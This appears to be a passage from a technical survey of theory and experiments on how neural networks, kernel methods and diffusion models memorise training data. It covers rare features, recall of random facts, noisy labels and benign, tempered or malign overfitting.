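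Without label noise, the 840 examples with only common features give 840 equations for 17 unknown weights, which determines them exactly. Each of the 146 examples with one rare feature then has a single unknown left, so one example is enough to determine a rare feature's weight. Suppose features 1 and 3 have weights 1 and 0.9, and an example contains features 1, 3 and 212, all with the value 1. If its label is 2.5, feature 212 must have a weight of 0.6.

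Any weight vector that fits all the labels contains these values, so the preference for short weights affects only the weights that the labels leave undetermined. Features that never appeared get a weight of zero. If two rare features appear only once, in the same example, the labels determine only their joint contribution, and the minimum-norm solution splits it equally between them. The prediction is then right when both appear as they did in that example, but usually wrong when only one appears.

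By Hastie and colleagues' formula, minimum-norm regression did much worse with ten times as many features as training examples, missing nine tenths of the signal. In that setting, all features were equally strong and present in every input. The ratio is the same here, but fewer than 100 of the 10,000 features appear in the training data, so the solution has far fewer weights to find. If every true weight is 1 or −1, the features that never appeared in training add about 0.05 to the test loss, compared with a loss of about 3 for always predicting zero.

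### How much a new combination costs

For labels without noise and any α above 1, Zhou and colleagues proved that the test loss is at most a constant times

s(ln²d/(ns))^(1 − 1/α),

with probability at least 0.99. For α = 2 this shrinks like 1/√n. They then considered test inputs that must contain some chosen set of features, however improbable the combination. The same bound holds, provided that the chosen features come from a list that covers all but a small share of the features seen in training. That share vanishes as n grows, if d grows no faster than a power of n. New combinations therefore cost nothing extra in the bound. The logarithms are large, as in many of these theorems, and for 1,000 examples and 10,000 features the guarantee on the length of the list is empty if its hidden constant is 1.

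Label noise changes the picture because a weight read off from one example includes that example's noise. If the label in the example above were 2.7 instead of 2.5, feature 212 would get a weight of 0.8. Every later prediction that involved the feature would be off by 0.2. For α above 2, where hardly any example contains two rare features, Zhou and colleagues proved that a feature the test inputs must contain adds about

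σ² ln d / (number of training examples with the feature)

to the loss. A combination of t features seen once each thus costs about tσ², apart from the logarithm, and features seen ten times cost a tenth as much. Zhou and colleagues had proved only the worst case in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, where each such feature costs about σ² ln d however often it has appeared.

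When the labels are noisy, the minimum-norm solution no longer fits them all, even though there are more weights than examples. No choice of 17 weights can reproduce 840 noisy labels, so the solution averages the noise in those examples, which contribute only about 17σ²/1,000 to the test error. But if an example has a rare feature that appears nowhere else, the solution memorises its label exactly, including the noise.

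A wrong label also does the most damage when a feature is rare. If the label of the only example with a given feature is 3 too high, the whole error goes into that feature's weight. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that memorisation can hurt composition when rare features are mislabelled or happen to coincide with other features or labels.

In simulations averaged over 50 runs, the error on rare features was roughly proportional to the label noise for most values of α between 1 and 4. At α = 1, the errors and test losses were higher. The formula for pᵢ gives an average of 2.7 rare features per example at this value, and only about 7% of examples contain none. These are too few to determine the common weights separately, and rare features seldom appear alone.

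### Adding up handwritten digits

Zhou and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave in a similar way by giving them three MNIST images at a time and asking for the sum of the digits. Low digits were common and high ones rare, with 77,435 zeros but only 955 eights in the full training set of 40,000 triplets. The researchers varied the number of nines from 100 to 550. Each test triplet combined a nine with two digits from 0 to 4, all from images the networks had not seen.

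One experiment compared two ways of arranging a ResNet-18. In the first, the network processed each of three images separately, and a final stage combined the results. That stage was a plain sum, a trained linear layer or a trained two-layer network. In the second, the network received the three images stacked like the colour channels of a photograph and mixed them from its first layer.

Zhou and colleagues found that the networks that processed the images separately had mean squared errors between about 0.5 and 2.25, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.7 to 1.5 in the sum. The network that mixed the images had mean squared errors between about 10 and 18, or a typical error of 3 to 4. For the networks that kept the images separate, the error fell as the number of nines grew, and the same trend appeared when the second digit counted double and the third triple.

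It is less clear how far this experiment concerns memorisation. The test uses new images of nines, so a network can't answer by recalling a stored one, and 100 nines may be enough to learn what a nine looks like. For each triplet containing a nine, Zhou and colleagues measured memorisation as the increase in loss when that triplet was left out of the training set. The average was 2.41, but the highest was 80.38. The square root of 80 is about 9, so networks trained without that triplet missed its sum by about 9, as they would if they mistook the nine for a zero. The networks thus memorised some badly written nines and recognised most others using what they had learned from other examples.

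Given the digit counts, and if order matters, roughly a third of the test combinations should also appear in the training set when it has 100 nines, and about two thirds when it has 550.

### Ten characters seen once

A second experiment matches the theorem more closely. Zhou and colleagues took ten images from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and gave each one a label from 0 to 9. Each image appeared in the training data exactly once, in one of 40,003 triplets. The test triplets combined two of these ten images with an ordinary digit from 0 to 4. No two of the ten images had appeared together in training, but the images themselves were the same, so the test measures whether the networks can recombine images they have seen, not whether they can recognise a new drawing of the same character.

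They trained each network once without weight decay and once with a heavy weight decay of 0.5. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Network | Test, no decay | Training, no decay | Test, heavy decay | Training, heavy decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate images, plain sum | 0.176 | 0.0004 | 2.87 | 0.0245 |
| Separate images, linear layer | 0.166 | 0.0004 | 1.55 | 0.0505 |
| Separate images, two layers | 0.135 | 0.0010 | 0.64 | 0.0264 |
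| Images mixed from the start | 22.97 | 0.0023 | 23.65 | 0.0375 |

The network with the plain sum works much like the linear model. It has learned the values of the two ordinary digits in a training triplet from thousands of other examples, so the label leaves only one possible value for the unfamiliar character. Once the network has stored that value, it can add it to any other value. The typical error on a new pair is about 0.4.

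The network that mixes the images fits the training data almost as well, but on new inputs it does worse than always answering 11, the average sum, which would have a loss of 16.7. This network can attach the label to the triplet as a whole, and part of a triplet is then of little use. To reuse a rare detail it has memorised, a network therefore also has to store that detail separately from whatever came with it.

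The plain-sum network has this separation and the addition built into its architecture, and the linear model has both by definition, so neither is evidence that a network would learn on its own to treat the images separately. The two-layer version is somewhat better evidence, because it had to learn how to combine the results and had the lowest error.

### What heavy weight decay changes

Zhou and colleagues label the runs with heavy weight decay "No Memorization" and conclude from the higher test losses that memorisation makes composition possible. The figures in the table do not support such a clear contrast.

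The separate networks trained with weight decay evidently kept most of what they had stored about the ten characters' labels, but lost precision. Their losses were between 0.64 and 2.87. A network with no information about these labels could at best guess the average for each pair, which would give a loss of at least 14.7.

The average training loss is a poor measure of how well the networks retained the Omniglot characters, because at most ten of the 40,003 training triplets contain one. If a network fit all the ordinary digits but predicted an average label for every character, its training loss would rise by only about 0.002. The plain-sum network's loss rose by 0.024. Most of that rise must come from triplets of ordinary digits, so weight decay made the network less exact on common cases too.

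With weight decay, the plain-sum and two-layer networks had nearly the same training loss, but the plain-sum network's test loss was more than four times as high. Some of the damage therefore depends on how the final stage combines the results.

There is still good reason to expect weight decay to hurt rare details most. In the linear model, suppose the weights of the common features are already correct and training penalises the square of a rare feature's weight with strength λ. For a feature that appears in m examples without other rare features, the penalty multiplies the weight by m/(m + λ). With λ = 1, a feature seen once loses half its weight, while one seen 500 times loses 0.2%. An input that combines two features, each seen once, is then subject to two large errors. This partly agrees with Zhou and colleagues' explanation, but it describes a gradual weakening of rare features rather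 than a switch between memorising and not memorising.

Another test fits the gradual account. Zhou and colleagues put 100 Omniglot images into the training set, ten for each label, and tested on triplets that each contained only one of these images. Weight decay raised the plain-sum network's loss from 0.07 to 0.83, still well below the loss of at least about 8 expected from a network that had learned none of the characters' labels.

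The loss on the ten special triplets themselves would be more direct evidence, as would results from otherwise identical networks trained without those triplets. Another useful test would be a regulariser aimed at memorisation, such as the one in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* that lowered accuracy on the smallest classes. Accuracy on larger classes sometimes improved and sometimes did not, so the effect was more selective than a general loss of precision. But each test image showed a single class, and the experiment therefore does not show whether the same regulariser would prevent a network from combining details it had seen once.

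## Rules and facts learned by the same network

In the models described so far, storing an example is worthwhile only if it lowers the error on new inputs. But people often want a network to remember facts for their own sake. You can't work out from a rule that the past tense of "go" is "went" or that the capital of France is Paris, and a language model that forgets these facts is worse even if it handles regular verbs well. *Stats or Facts* separates learning rules from remembering facts by using a small artificial language. The language combines a stream of generic tokens that follow statistical patterns with a stream of paired tokens that represent facts.

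In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) proposed a simpler data model for which they could calculate the learner's errors. Each of n training inputs x consists of d independent Gaussian numbers. With probability 1 − ε, the label follows the *rule*, which is the sign of w⋆·x for a fixed weight vector w⋆ that the learner does not know. With probability ε, a coin toss decides the label, and the example is a *fact*. The learner sees the inputs and labels but not which examples are facts.

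The test error is the share of new inputs on which the learner disagrees with the rule. The *recall error* is the share of facts in the training set that it mislabels when it sees their inputs again. Guessing gives 50% on both.

The idea came from a conversation with ChatGPT in early 2025, which Farné and colleagues reprint. The chatbot first attributed a similar model to a nonexistent paper, then proposed this one when asked for a suggestion.

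### What the second score changes

About half of the facts agree with the rule by chance, so the training data are indistinguishable from data generated by a rule with a share ε/2 of the labels flipped, or 5% when ε = 0.1. If test error were the only score, this would be the familiar problem of whether a model can fit flipped labels benignly, and a learner that ignored every wrong label would do well. Here the learner is also tested on recall of the facts, and it would get about half of them wrong.

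The model also differs from Feldman's, in which storing a singleton helps classify new members of its subpopulation. Here, a fact carries no information about any other input, so storing it improves only the recall score. By Feldman's definition, a perfectly recalled fact has a memorisation score of 0.5, because a network trained without it would still guess the label correctly half the time.

### A linear model has to choose

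To recall more than half of the facts, a linear classifier has to turn its weights away from w⋆, which raises its test error.

Farné and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and 2.2 training examples per dimension in their plots. By their formulas, linear regression without a penalty then has a test error of 22.9% and a recall error, the share of facts it gets wrong, of 19.6%. The ridge penalty that generalises best lowers the test error to 20.8% but raises the recall error to 24.4%.

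Changing the loss improves only recall. With the hinge loss and ε = 0.1, a linear model can fit every label up to about 3.8 examples per dimension, instead of one, so it can recall every fact in this example. But no penalty made both errors reasonably low.

This choice did not arise for the linear classifier for two noisy clusters because it had 100 dimensions per example, nearly all of which could be used to store labels. Here there are fewer dimensions than examples, but a nonlinear model can compensate by computing additional features from the same inputs.

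### The two parts of a kernel

A *kernel* K(x, x′) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A *kernel method* predicts from a weighted sum of a new input's similarities to the training examples,

f(x) = Σ wᵢK(x, xᵢ),

and learns only the weights wᵢ. A two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer becomes a kernel method as its width grows without limit, and its activation function determines the kernel.

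The kernels in this analysis depend only on ρ = x·x′/d. This is about 1 when x and x′ are the same input, and has a typical size of 1/√d when they are different. We can split such a kernel into a constant K(0), a linear part K′(0)ρ, and a nonlinear remainder that begins with a multiple of ρ². For two different inputs, the remainder is of order 1/d, which is negligible in high dimension. For an input compared with itself, it is K(1) − K(0) − K′(0). Two coefficients therefore describe the kernel:

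a² = K′(0) and b² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0).

The linear part carries information from one example to another, so the kernel method can use it to learn the rule. The remainder has an effect only when a training input appears again, so it works like a look-up table. The constant affects neither error.

In the ReLU kernel, an input's similarity to itself is 0.5, of which 0.159 comes from the constant, 0.25 from the linear part and 0.091 from the remainder.

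Farné and colleagues calculated both errors in the limit where n and d grow with n/d fixed. Multiplying a and b by the same number has the same effect as changing the penalty, so what matters is their ratio, which they express as an angle:

θ = arctan(a/b).

A purely linear kernel has an angle of π/2, or 1.57, and a pure look-up table has an angle of zero.

### How much of the kernel should store facts

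*Kernel ridge regression* is a kernel method with the squared loss and a ridge penalty of strength λ. It finds the weights by solving a system of linear equations whose matrix holds the similarity of every pair of training examples, with λ added to each diagonal entry. The nonlinear remainder adds b² to the same diagonal entries and almost nothing elsewhere, so the weights depend on b² and λ only through their sum. The same is true of the test error, because the remainder contributes almost nothing on new inputs.

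Both b² and the penalty λ keep the linear part from fitting random labels, but only the penalty reduces recall. The prediction for training example i misses its label by λwᵢ, so a penalty leaves labels partly unfitted. The remainder adds b²wᵢ to the prediction, which brings it closer to the label.

The test error is lowest when

(b² + λ)/a² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

The right-hand side is the label variance that a linear function cannot explain, divided by the variance that it can. With ε = 0.1, a linear function explains 2(0.9)²/π, or about 52%, of the variance, so the ratio is 0.94.

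If λ is close to zero, the kernel has to supply the whole amount through b². This gives the best angle,

θ = arctan[(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)^(−1/2)],

which is 0.80 for ε = 0.1. At this angle, kernel ridge regression recalls every fact and also reaches the lowest test error that it can achieve with any of these kernels. The best angle does not depend on the number of examples. With more facts it becomes smaller, falling to 0.41 when half of the labels are random.

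A kernel with a larger angle stores too little in its remainder, and the best penalty makes up the difference:

λ = a²(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − b².

For the ReLU kernel, whose angle is 1.03, this is 0.235 − 0.091 = 0.144. If the angle is below the best one, b² is already too large, and adding a penalty increases the test error.

The table shows the formulas applied to the same example, with ε = 0.1 and 2.2 examples per dimension. The erf function is a smooth, S-shaped activation.

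| Kernel | Angle | Test error, no penalty | Recall error, no penalty | Test error, best penalty | Recall error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.57 | 22.9% | 19.6% | 20.8% | 24.4% |
| erf | 1.27 | 22.1% | 0 | 20.8% | 16.7% |
| ReLU | 1.03 | 21.2% | 0 | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| Best angle | 0.80 | 20.8% | 0 | 20.8% | 0 |
| More nonlinear | 0.50 | 21.5% | 0 | 21.5% | 0 |

The first four kernels do equally well on test error once each has its best penalty, but their recall scores differ. For the ReLU kernel, recalling every fact raises test error by only 0.4 percentage points here. The trade-off between recall and test error is larger when facts are common. With ε = 0.5 and four examples per dimension, the best penalty lowers the ReLU kernel's test error from 29.0% to 28.0%, but the kernel then gets 22% of the facts wrong.

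The hinge loss has no such ideal angle. With the best penalty for this loss, the ReLU kernel reaches a test error of 20.3%, but it gives up some recall to do so. This is close to the 20.1% of the best possible learner that is given how the data are generated, but not w⋆ or which labels are facts. If the kernel has to recall every fact, its best test error is almost the same under the hinge loss as under the squared loss.

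The formulas come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. Simulations with 3,000 dimensions agreed closely with the formulas. Two kernels with the same a and b also gave matching results, as the theory predicts.

In this model, recall is tested only on exact training inputs. The kernels a²ρ + b²ρ² and a²ρ + b²ρ¹⁰ have the same two errors, but when a training input is altered so that ρ = 0.9, the remainder keeps 81% of its strength in the first kernel and only 35% in the second. This difference would matter in practice, because people who ask a language model for a fact rarely use the wording of its training text.

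### How quickly the rule error falls

Kernel ridge regression learns the rule slowly. With ε = 0.1 and many examples per dimension, the formulas of Farné and colleagues give

test error ≈ 0.31√(d/n) for kernel ridge regression, and

test error ≈ 0.67 d/n for the best possible learner.

With 100 examples per dimension, these are 3.1% and 0.7%. Kernel ridge regression would need about 20 times as many examples to match the best learner.

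The factor 0.31 is the same for every kernel with a linear part and every fixed penalty, and the rate also holds as the penalty goes to zero. Perfect recall therefore does not change how fast the error falls. The slow rate comes from the squared loss, and kernel ridge regression has it even when there are no facts. A linear model trained with the hinge loss achieves the fast rate when there are no facts. Numerical results suggest that training with the hinge loss also gives a slow rate when there are facts, and Farné and colleagues conjecture that this holds for all their kernels and penalties.

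A loss function designed for this problem would let a linear model learn the rule at the fast rate, but that model could not store the facts. It is not yet known whether any neural network can learn the rule at the fast rate and also recall the facts. The kernel results do not answer this question because a kernel's features are fixed, whereas most neural networks learn theirs. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes an exception, the "lazy" training of very wide networks, in which the features stay nearly fixed. Farné and colleagues suggest that a wide two-layer network with a trainable first layer might succeed, but nobody has yet solved that case.

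### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles

Farné and colleagues built a version of the task with real images from CIFAR-10. The rule is that cats have the label +1 and dogs −1. The facts are pictures of automobiles with random labels. They measured the test error on 2,000 new pictures of cats and dogs, and the recall error on the automobiles in the training set.

The first experiment used a kernel method with 12,288 training pictures, a fifth of them automobiles. The kernel's width determines how quickly the similarity between two images falls with the distance between them. The width that gave the lowest test error was narrower with almost no penalty than with the best penalty. The theory predicts the same order for the hinge loss, but its numbers do not carry over to the photographs. Two kernels with the same a and b gave different results on the photographs, so these two coefficients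 no longer fully determine the outcome.

They then compared fixed features with learned ones, using 6,144 training pictures, of which 1,228 were automobiles. They trained convolutional networks with two and four layers, each with about 2.7 million weights, on all the labels without a penalty. They froze each network's features and fitted a new *readout*, the final weighted sum that produces the answer, using ridge penalties of every strength from zero to infinity. A two-layer network with random, untrained features served as the comparison.

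With random features, there was the usual trade-off between memorising the random labels and reducing test error. The readout trained without a penalty reproduced the random labels, but the one with the lowest test error failed to reproduce a substantial share of them. Training the two-layer network improved both scores but did not remove the trade-off. With the trained four-layer network, the readout with the lowest test error still reproduced all 1,228 random labels and had a substantially lower test error.

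The four-layer network passes only 432 numbers per picture to its readout. With random features, 432 numbers were too few to fit the automobiles' labels, even without a penalty. Training must therefore have arranged the features so that a simple readout could recover the labels.

The test is easier than it looks because the network learned its features from the random labels without any penalty, and the researchers penalised only the readout afterwards, when the features already contained the facts. In a stricter experiment, they penalised all the weights throughout training. The deeper networks again kept perfect recall while their test error fell, but several runs near the lowest test error reached the time limit before training had settled.

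The images also make the facts easier to separate from the rule. In the Gaussian model, an input doesn't indicate whether its label is a fact. In the CIFAR-10 version, every fact is the label of an automobile image and the rule applies only to cats and dogs, so a network that recognises automobiles can treat those images separately. Putting random labels on some of the cats and dogs would have been closer to the theory.

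The experiment does not explain how training produces such features. Farné and colleagues also say it does not show that depth is the cause. The two networks differ in other ways. For example, the two-layer network averages blocks of pixels before its first learned layer, which discards detail.

### A rule masked by stored labels

A network can also learn a rule internally without following it in its answers. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer ReLU networks to add two numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113). They trained on half of the 12,769 possible sums and replaced up to 80% of the training answers with wrong ones.

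On such tasks, networks tend to learn weights that rise and fall like waves as the input number increases. For each hidden unit, Liu and Lu kept the strongest wave in its weights and discarded the rest. When 80% of the training answers were wrong, the original network did badly on new sums, but the filtered network was nearly perfect. A network built from the discarded parts could reproduce many of the wrong answers but did poorly on new sums.

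The filter relies on knowing that waves can solve this task, so it would not work on a task whose solution is unknown. But it does not supply the rule, because waves give correct sums only if their phases (starting points) match in a particular way. Liu and Lu found that the phases in the trained networks did match.

The Rules-and-Facts model requires one network to learn the rule and also memorise the facts, and these networks still fail to do both when most labels are wrong. The unfiltered network reproduces the stored answers but not the rule, and the filtering that recovers the rule removes much of what was stored.

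Widening the networks helped, and once they were large enough to fit all the labels, making them larger never lowered test accuracy. Early in training, the networks fit wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones, the reverse of what Kubo and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10. Liu and Lu also found that networks fit wrong labels faster on handwritten digits. They attribute this to computing each training step from the whole dataset, which can give each wrong label a stronger influence than each correct one.

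### Exceptions that distort the rule

Random facts pull a model in unrelated directions, so their effects on the rule largely average out. A single exception can interfere more with the rule if it involves the same items. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, studied a ranking with one exception. Suppose that nine teams are ranked from A to I and each beats the next, but F also beats D, which ranks higher. A learner trained only on these results should still infer that A beats C and that C beats G.

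They solved kernel ridge regression exactly for this task, with kernels that treat all the teams alike. The method gives each team j a rank rⱼ. For a pair of teams j and k that it has not seen together, it predicts rⱼ − rₖ. For a training pair with label y, it predicts

my + (1 − m)(rⱼ − rₖ), with m = c/(c + λ).

Here λ is the scaled penalty, and c runs from 0 for a kernel that treats the two teams separately to 1 for one that treats every pair as a unit. For a ReLU network, c is about 0.15. The ranks express the rule, and the term my is a look-up table for the training pairs. The model cannot store the exception when c = 0 and cannot generalise when c = 1.

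Between these extremes, the exception distorts the ranks. Keeping the weights small pulls the ranks of A, B and C down towards zero and those of G, H and I up towards zero. The ranks still fall within each group, but they typically rise from D to F. If c or the penalty is large enough, G ranks above C, and the model predicts the wrong winner. Without the exception, these kernels never make such an error when c is below 1.

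A stronger regularisation penalty can therefore make this model wrong about both C against G and some of the training results around the exception. In the Rules-and-Facts model, by contrast, a moderate penalty could improve learning of the rule while worsening memory of the facts.

Cheng and Lippl then trained four language models with one to four billion parameters on rankings of this kind, using sports teams and poker hands. The models usually got comparisons within a group right, such as A against C. They were much less reliable on comparisons across the exception, and some did worse than chance. When the researchers trained only the readout and increased the penalty for changing it, accuracy on C against G eventually fell below 50%, while accuracy on A against C declined but never fell below chance. Adding more teams outside the loop did more harm than lengthening the loop, as the kernel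 theory had predicted.

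## Where the results change: low dimension, attention and diffusion models

Most of the theorems so far assume that inputs have many dimensions and come from a single source, that the model learns by changing its weights, and that its task is to predict a label. The results on kernels also assume that the features are fixed. Recent papers drop these assumptions one at a time, and in several cases overfitting is no longer benign.

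### When the dimension stays fixed

In three dimensions, noise vectors are no longer nearly orthogonal. The cosine of the angle between two of them is typically around 0.6, and adding examples brings them closer together. A linear classifier then cannot fit many wrong labels. A more flexible model can, but it has to store each wrong label by location, so its predictions are also wrong in a small region around the mislabelled example.

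With n examples spread over a region of fixed size, each accounts for about 1/n of the volume. If every wrong label spoils a fixed fraction of its example's share, the total spoiled volume does not depend on n, because more data makes the spoiled regions smaller but also more numerous.

In 2022, Mallinar and colleagues divided overfitting into three kinds by what happens to the test error as n grows. In benign overfitting, it approaches the best possible error. In *tempered* overfitting, it settles at a higher level. In *catastrophic* overfitting, it grows without limit in regression, or approaches that of random guessing in classification. The nearest-neighbour rule is tempered. With two classes and 10% of labels wrong at random, its error on equally noisy test labels is 18%, compared with a best possible error of 10%.

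*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such results. For two-layer networks on a simple task with flipped labels, Kornowski and colleagues proved in 2023 that overfitting is benign when the input dimension d exceeds about n² log n, but tempered in one dimension. The result can also depend on the error measure. For minimum-norm networks with one-dimensional input, Joshi and colleagues found tempered overfitting under absolute error and catastrophic overfitting under squared error.

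The new theorem in the paper covers any sufficiently smooth function that fits every noisy label. It measures roughness by the *Sobolev norm*, which adds up the sizes of a function and its partial derivatives up to order k, with sizes computed from p-th powers. Suppose that k lies between d/p and 1.5d/p, that the inputs fill a bounded region fairly evenly, and that n is large enough. Then, with high probability, every fitting function whose norm is at most γ times the smallest possible has an excess error of at least

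Cγ^(−pd/(kp−d)),

where C does not depend on n.

The exponent comes from a scaling argument. Adding a bump of radius r and height 1 to a function adds about r^(d−kp) to the p-th power of its norm, so narrow bumps add a lot. Placing a bump on each example, with a radius of about n^(−1/d), the typical distance between neighbours, fits all the labels. The n bumps together add about n^(kp/d), so the p-th power of the smoothest fit's norm is at most about n^(kp/d). For a function with γ times the smallest norm, this limit is γ^p times larger. Such a function cannot return from the wrong label to the right one within a distance much shorter than γ^(−p/(kp−d))·n^(−1/d) around most of the mislabelled examples. Raising this distance to the power d and multiplying by the number of wrong labels, which is proportional to n, gives the share in the theorem.

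With three input dimensions, two derivatives and p = 2, the exponent is −6, so a function with twice the smallest norm could have as little as 1/64 of the error. The bound therefore doesn't rule out low error for fits that get rougher as n grows. Haas and colleagues showed in 2023 that kernel regression can overfit benignly in a fixed dimension if the kernel's width is right. The theorem doesn't contradict the high-dimensional results, because both C and the required n depend on d.

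### Joining two inputs

A classifier may receive data from several sources, such as two sensors. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, compared a learner that uses one of two inputs with a learner that joins them into one vector. The first input is Gaussian, and the second is a linear function of the first plus independent Gaussian variation. Each learner uses the minimum-norm solution to predict either a number or its sign.

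Bartlett and colleagues showed that overfitting does little harm in linear regression when a few strong directions hold the signal and far more weak directions than training examples absorb the label noise. Liu and Xia proved that if each of two inputs meets these conditions on its own, the joined input does too, however strongly the two are correlated.

Outside this safe case, joining two inputs can make overfitting harmful even when it is benign for each input alone, and the reverse can also happen. In one example of the reverse, the first input has a strong direction, but the number of its weak directions that matter is only proportional to n, so too much label noise reaches the predictions. The second has about n³ equally weak directions, which are enough to absorb the label noise, but it loses the signal. The joined input has both the strong direction and enough weak directions, so overfitting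 is benign.

A tiny disturbance can have the opposite effect. Suppose the first input has one direction of variance 1 and n³ directions of variance n^(−4). The second is a copy with extra variance n^(−2) in cn of the weak directions, where c is a large enough constant. The extra variance totals only about c/n, which vanishes as n grows. But most of the weak variance now lies in cn directions, too few to spread the label noise thinly. The noise term n/b in Bartlett and colleagues' formula tends to zero for the first input but to c/(c + 1)² for the second. It does not tend to zero when the two inputs are joined, either.

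Classification has no comparable safe case. Its outcome depends on how much signal survives in the fitted weights compared with the interference from other directions, and joining inputs can change both. Liu and Xia found that the joined input can be benign or not, regardless of whether both, one or neither of the inputs is benign alone. Joining can also make classification benign while regression on the same data stays harmful. These are limiting results for carefully chosen Gaussian inputs and linear rules, so they show that these outcomes are possible, but not how often they occur with real sensors.

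### Attention and examples in the prompt

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, process a sequence of vectors called tokens. Their *attention* layers take weighted averages of the tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens. In 2024, Magen and colleagues proved that overfitting can be benign for a single attention head after just two steps of gradient descent on inputs made of signal and noise tokens, but only if the signal-to-noise ratio is large enough.

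A trained transformer can also learn a new task from labelled examples in its input, without changing its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and Frei and Vardi showed in 2024 that a simplified transformer can overfit such examples benignly. Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, ran experiments on a model of this type. Each task consists of two noisy clusters centred on μ and −μ, with a new random μ of length R. The model receives N labelled examples and a new input x, and computes

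μ̂·(Wx), with μ̂ = (1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

Training on many tasks adjusts only the matrix W. If W is the identity, the model is exactly the averaging classifier for two noisy clusters. The model "memorises" a wrong label in its context if it outputs that label when it classifies the same example again.

With 20 examples in 1,500 dimensions, R = 8.97 and 20% of all labels flipped, the model reproduced 99% of the context labels. It also agreed with 80% of the labels on new inputs, the maximum possible when a fifth of them are wrong. The averaging rule alone predicts both results. When 4 of the 20 labels are wrong, a mislabelled example adds about 79 to the margin for its own wrong label and the other examples subtract about 52, leaving about 27 in favour of the wrong label. On a new input, the margin averages 48, with a spread of 10.

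When R was only 1.35, the model did no better than chance on new inputs and reproduced about 75% of the context labels. Averaging would have reproduced nearly all of them, so training evidently did not find a suitable W.

Other results are harder to interpret. Chandrupatla and colleagues report benign overfitting even when they flipped 40% of the context labels and left the labels of new inputs correct. At that rate, at least half of the 20 labels are wrong in about a quarter of tasks, which limits any learner to about 81% accuracy on new inputs. Yet they say the model generalises well and that the flips mainly lowered accuracy on the training tasks. This would make sense if the evaluation tasks had correct labels, but then the experiment would not show that the model stored wrong labels. They also tested GPT-4o-mini, an older commercial model, by hiding one context label at a time. That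 test doesn't measure memorisation, because the model has to predict the hidden label.

### Diffusion models learn the wrong target

A *diffusion model* generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. During training, the network receives an image with added noise and learns to predict the noise. It thereby learns the *score*, a function that points from a noisy image towards more probable ones. Two 2026 papers find that diffusion models do not show the benign overfitting seen in linear regression, even though both are trained by minimising a squared error.

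A perfect fit means something different in a diffusion model than in regression. In regression, it includes random label errors, which a benign model spreads over directions that hardly affect its predictions on new data. In a diffusion model, averaging over many draws of the added noise removes the randomness from the target. The best fit to the training data is then the *empirical score*, which would be correct if the training images were the only images that existed. A generator that uses this score copies whole training images, whereas the earlier models memorised labels.

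Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, derived a limit that holds for any network. If s is the learned function, a the empirical score and b the true score, then

|s − a|² + |s − b|² ≥ ½|a − b|².

The first term corresponds to training error and the second to test error, so both can be small only if the two scores are close. When little noise has been added, the two scores are far apart because the noisy training images form separate clusters around the originals.

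Their main theorem turns this into a minimum number of images,

n ≥ (8σ√d)^(−d′/2),

where σ is the lowest noise level used in training, d is the number of pixel values and d′ is the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of ways in which the images can vary. For d = 3,072 and σ = 0.00045, the formula requires about 10 million images if d′ = 20 and about 100 trillion if d′ = 40. The constants are loose, however. Farghly and colleagues cite diffusion times of 0.001 and 0.00001 as common lower cut-offs. Even the smaller one corresponds to a σ of about 0.0045, which makes the quantity in brackets about 2, so the formula then sets no limit for images of this size.

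The source of the harm is clearer in a linear version of the problem. With fewer training images than pixels, the training images do not vary in many directions. The learner treats any variation in these directions as added noise and removes it, but new images do vary there, so they lose real content. In ordinary regression, the minimum-norm solution gives such directions zero weight, which misses some signal but adds no further error.

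In this linear model, if the images vary more than the added noise, test error rises with the number of features until there are as many features as pixels, and then stays constant. If the noise makes up 18% of a noisy image's variance and there are far more pixels than images, Farghly and colleagues' formula gives a final error about 20 times that of always predicting zero. They saw a similar progression in standard image generators trained on part of CIFAR-10. The smallest networks produced poor images, larger ones produced good new images, and the largest produced copies of training images.

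### Does double descent survive?

Farghly and colleagues conclude that test error follows the traditional U-shaped curve, without a second descent. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* finds one when each of the n images has a fixed set of m noise draws. With a network of p random features, test error begins to rise when p is about n and peaks when p is about nm, where the network can fit all nm noisy images. It then falls but settles above its earlier minimum.

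As in linear regression, the peak occurs because the network fits particular random draws. Beyond the peak, this source of error shrinks, but the systematic error keeps growing because the network approaches the empirical score. The preference for small weights works as well as in regression, but here it leads to the function that copies the training images. The paper calls this *malign* overfitting.

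The two papers differ mainly in the value of m. Farghly and colleagues average over all possible noise draws in their linear model, which amounts to an infinite m, so the model never reaches the peak. In practice, training uses fresh noise each time an image appears, so m is finite but large. For a standard model on CIFAR-10, m is about 2,000. With 50,000 images, this puts the peak at around 100 million random features. Ordinary models would therefore be on the rising part of the curve, where the two papers' results agree.

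Large networks can be the best choice if something stops them from reaching the empirical score. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, large random-feature models with the best ridge penalty beat unregularised ones of any size. The same held for image generators trained on up to 8,192 small face images, with early stopping in place of the penalty. Farghly and colleagues also point to early stopping, and to the way a network's output changes smoothly with the noise level.

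### A signal channel and a reservoir

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, drop the assumption of fixed features. They follow a network's outputs on its training examples and divide the possible patterns of error into those that training reduces (the *signal channel*) and those that it never reduces (the *reservoir*).

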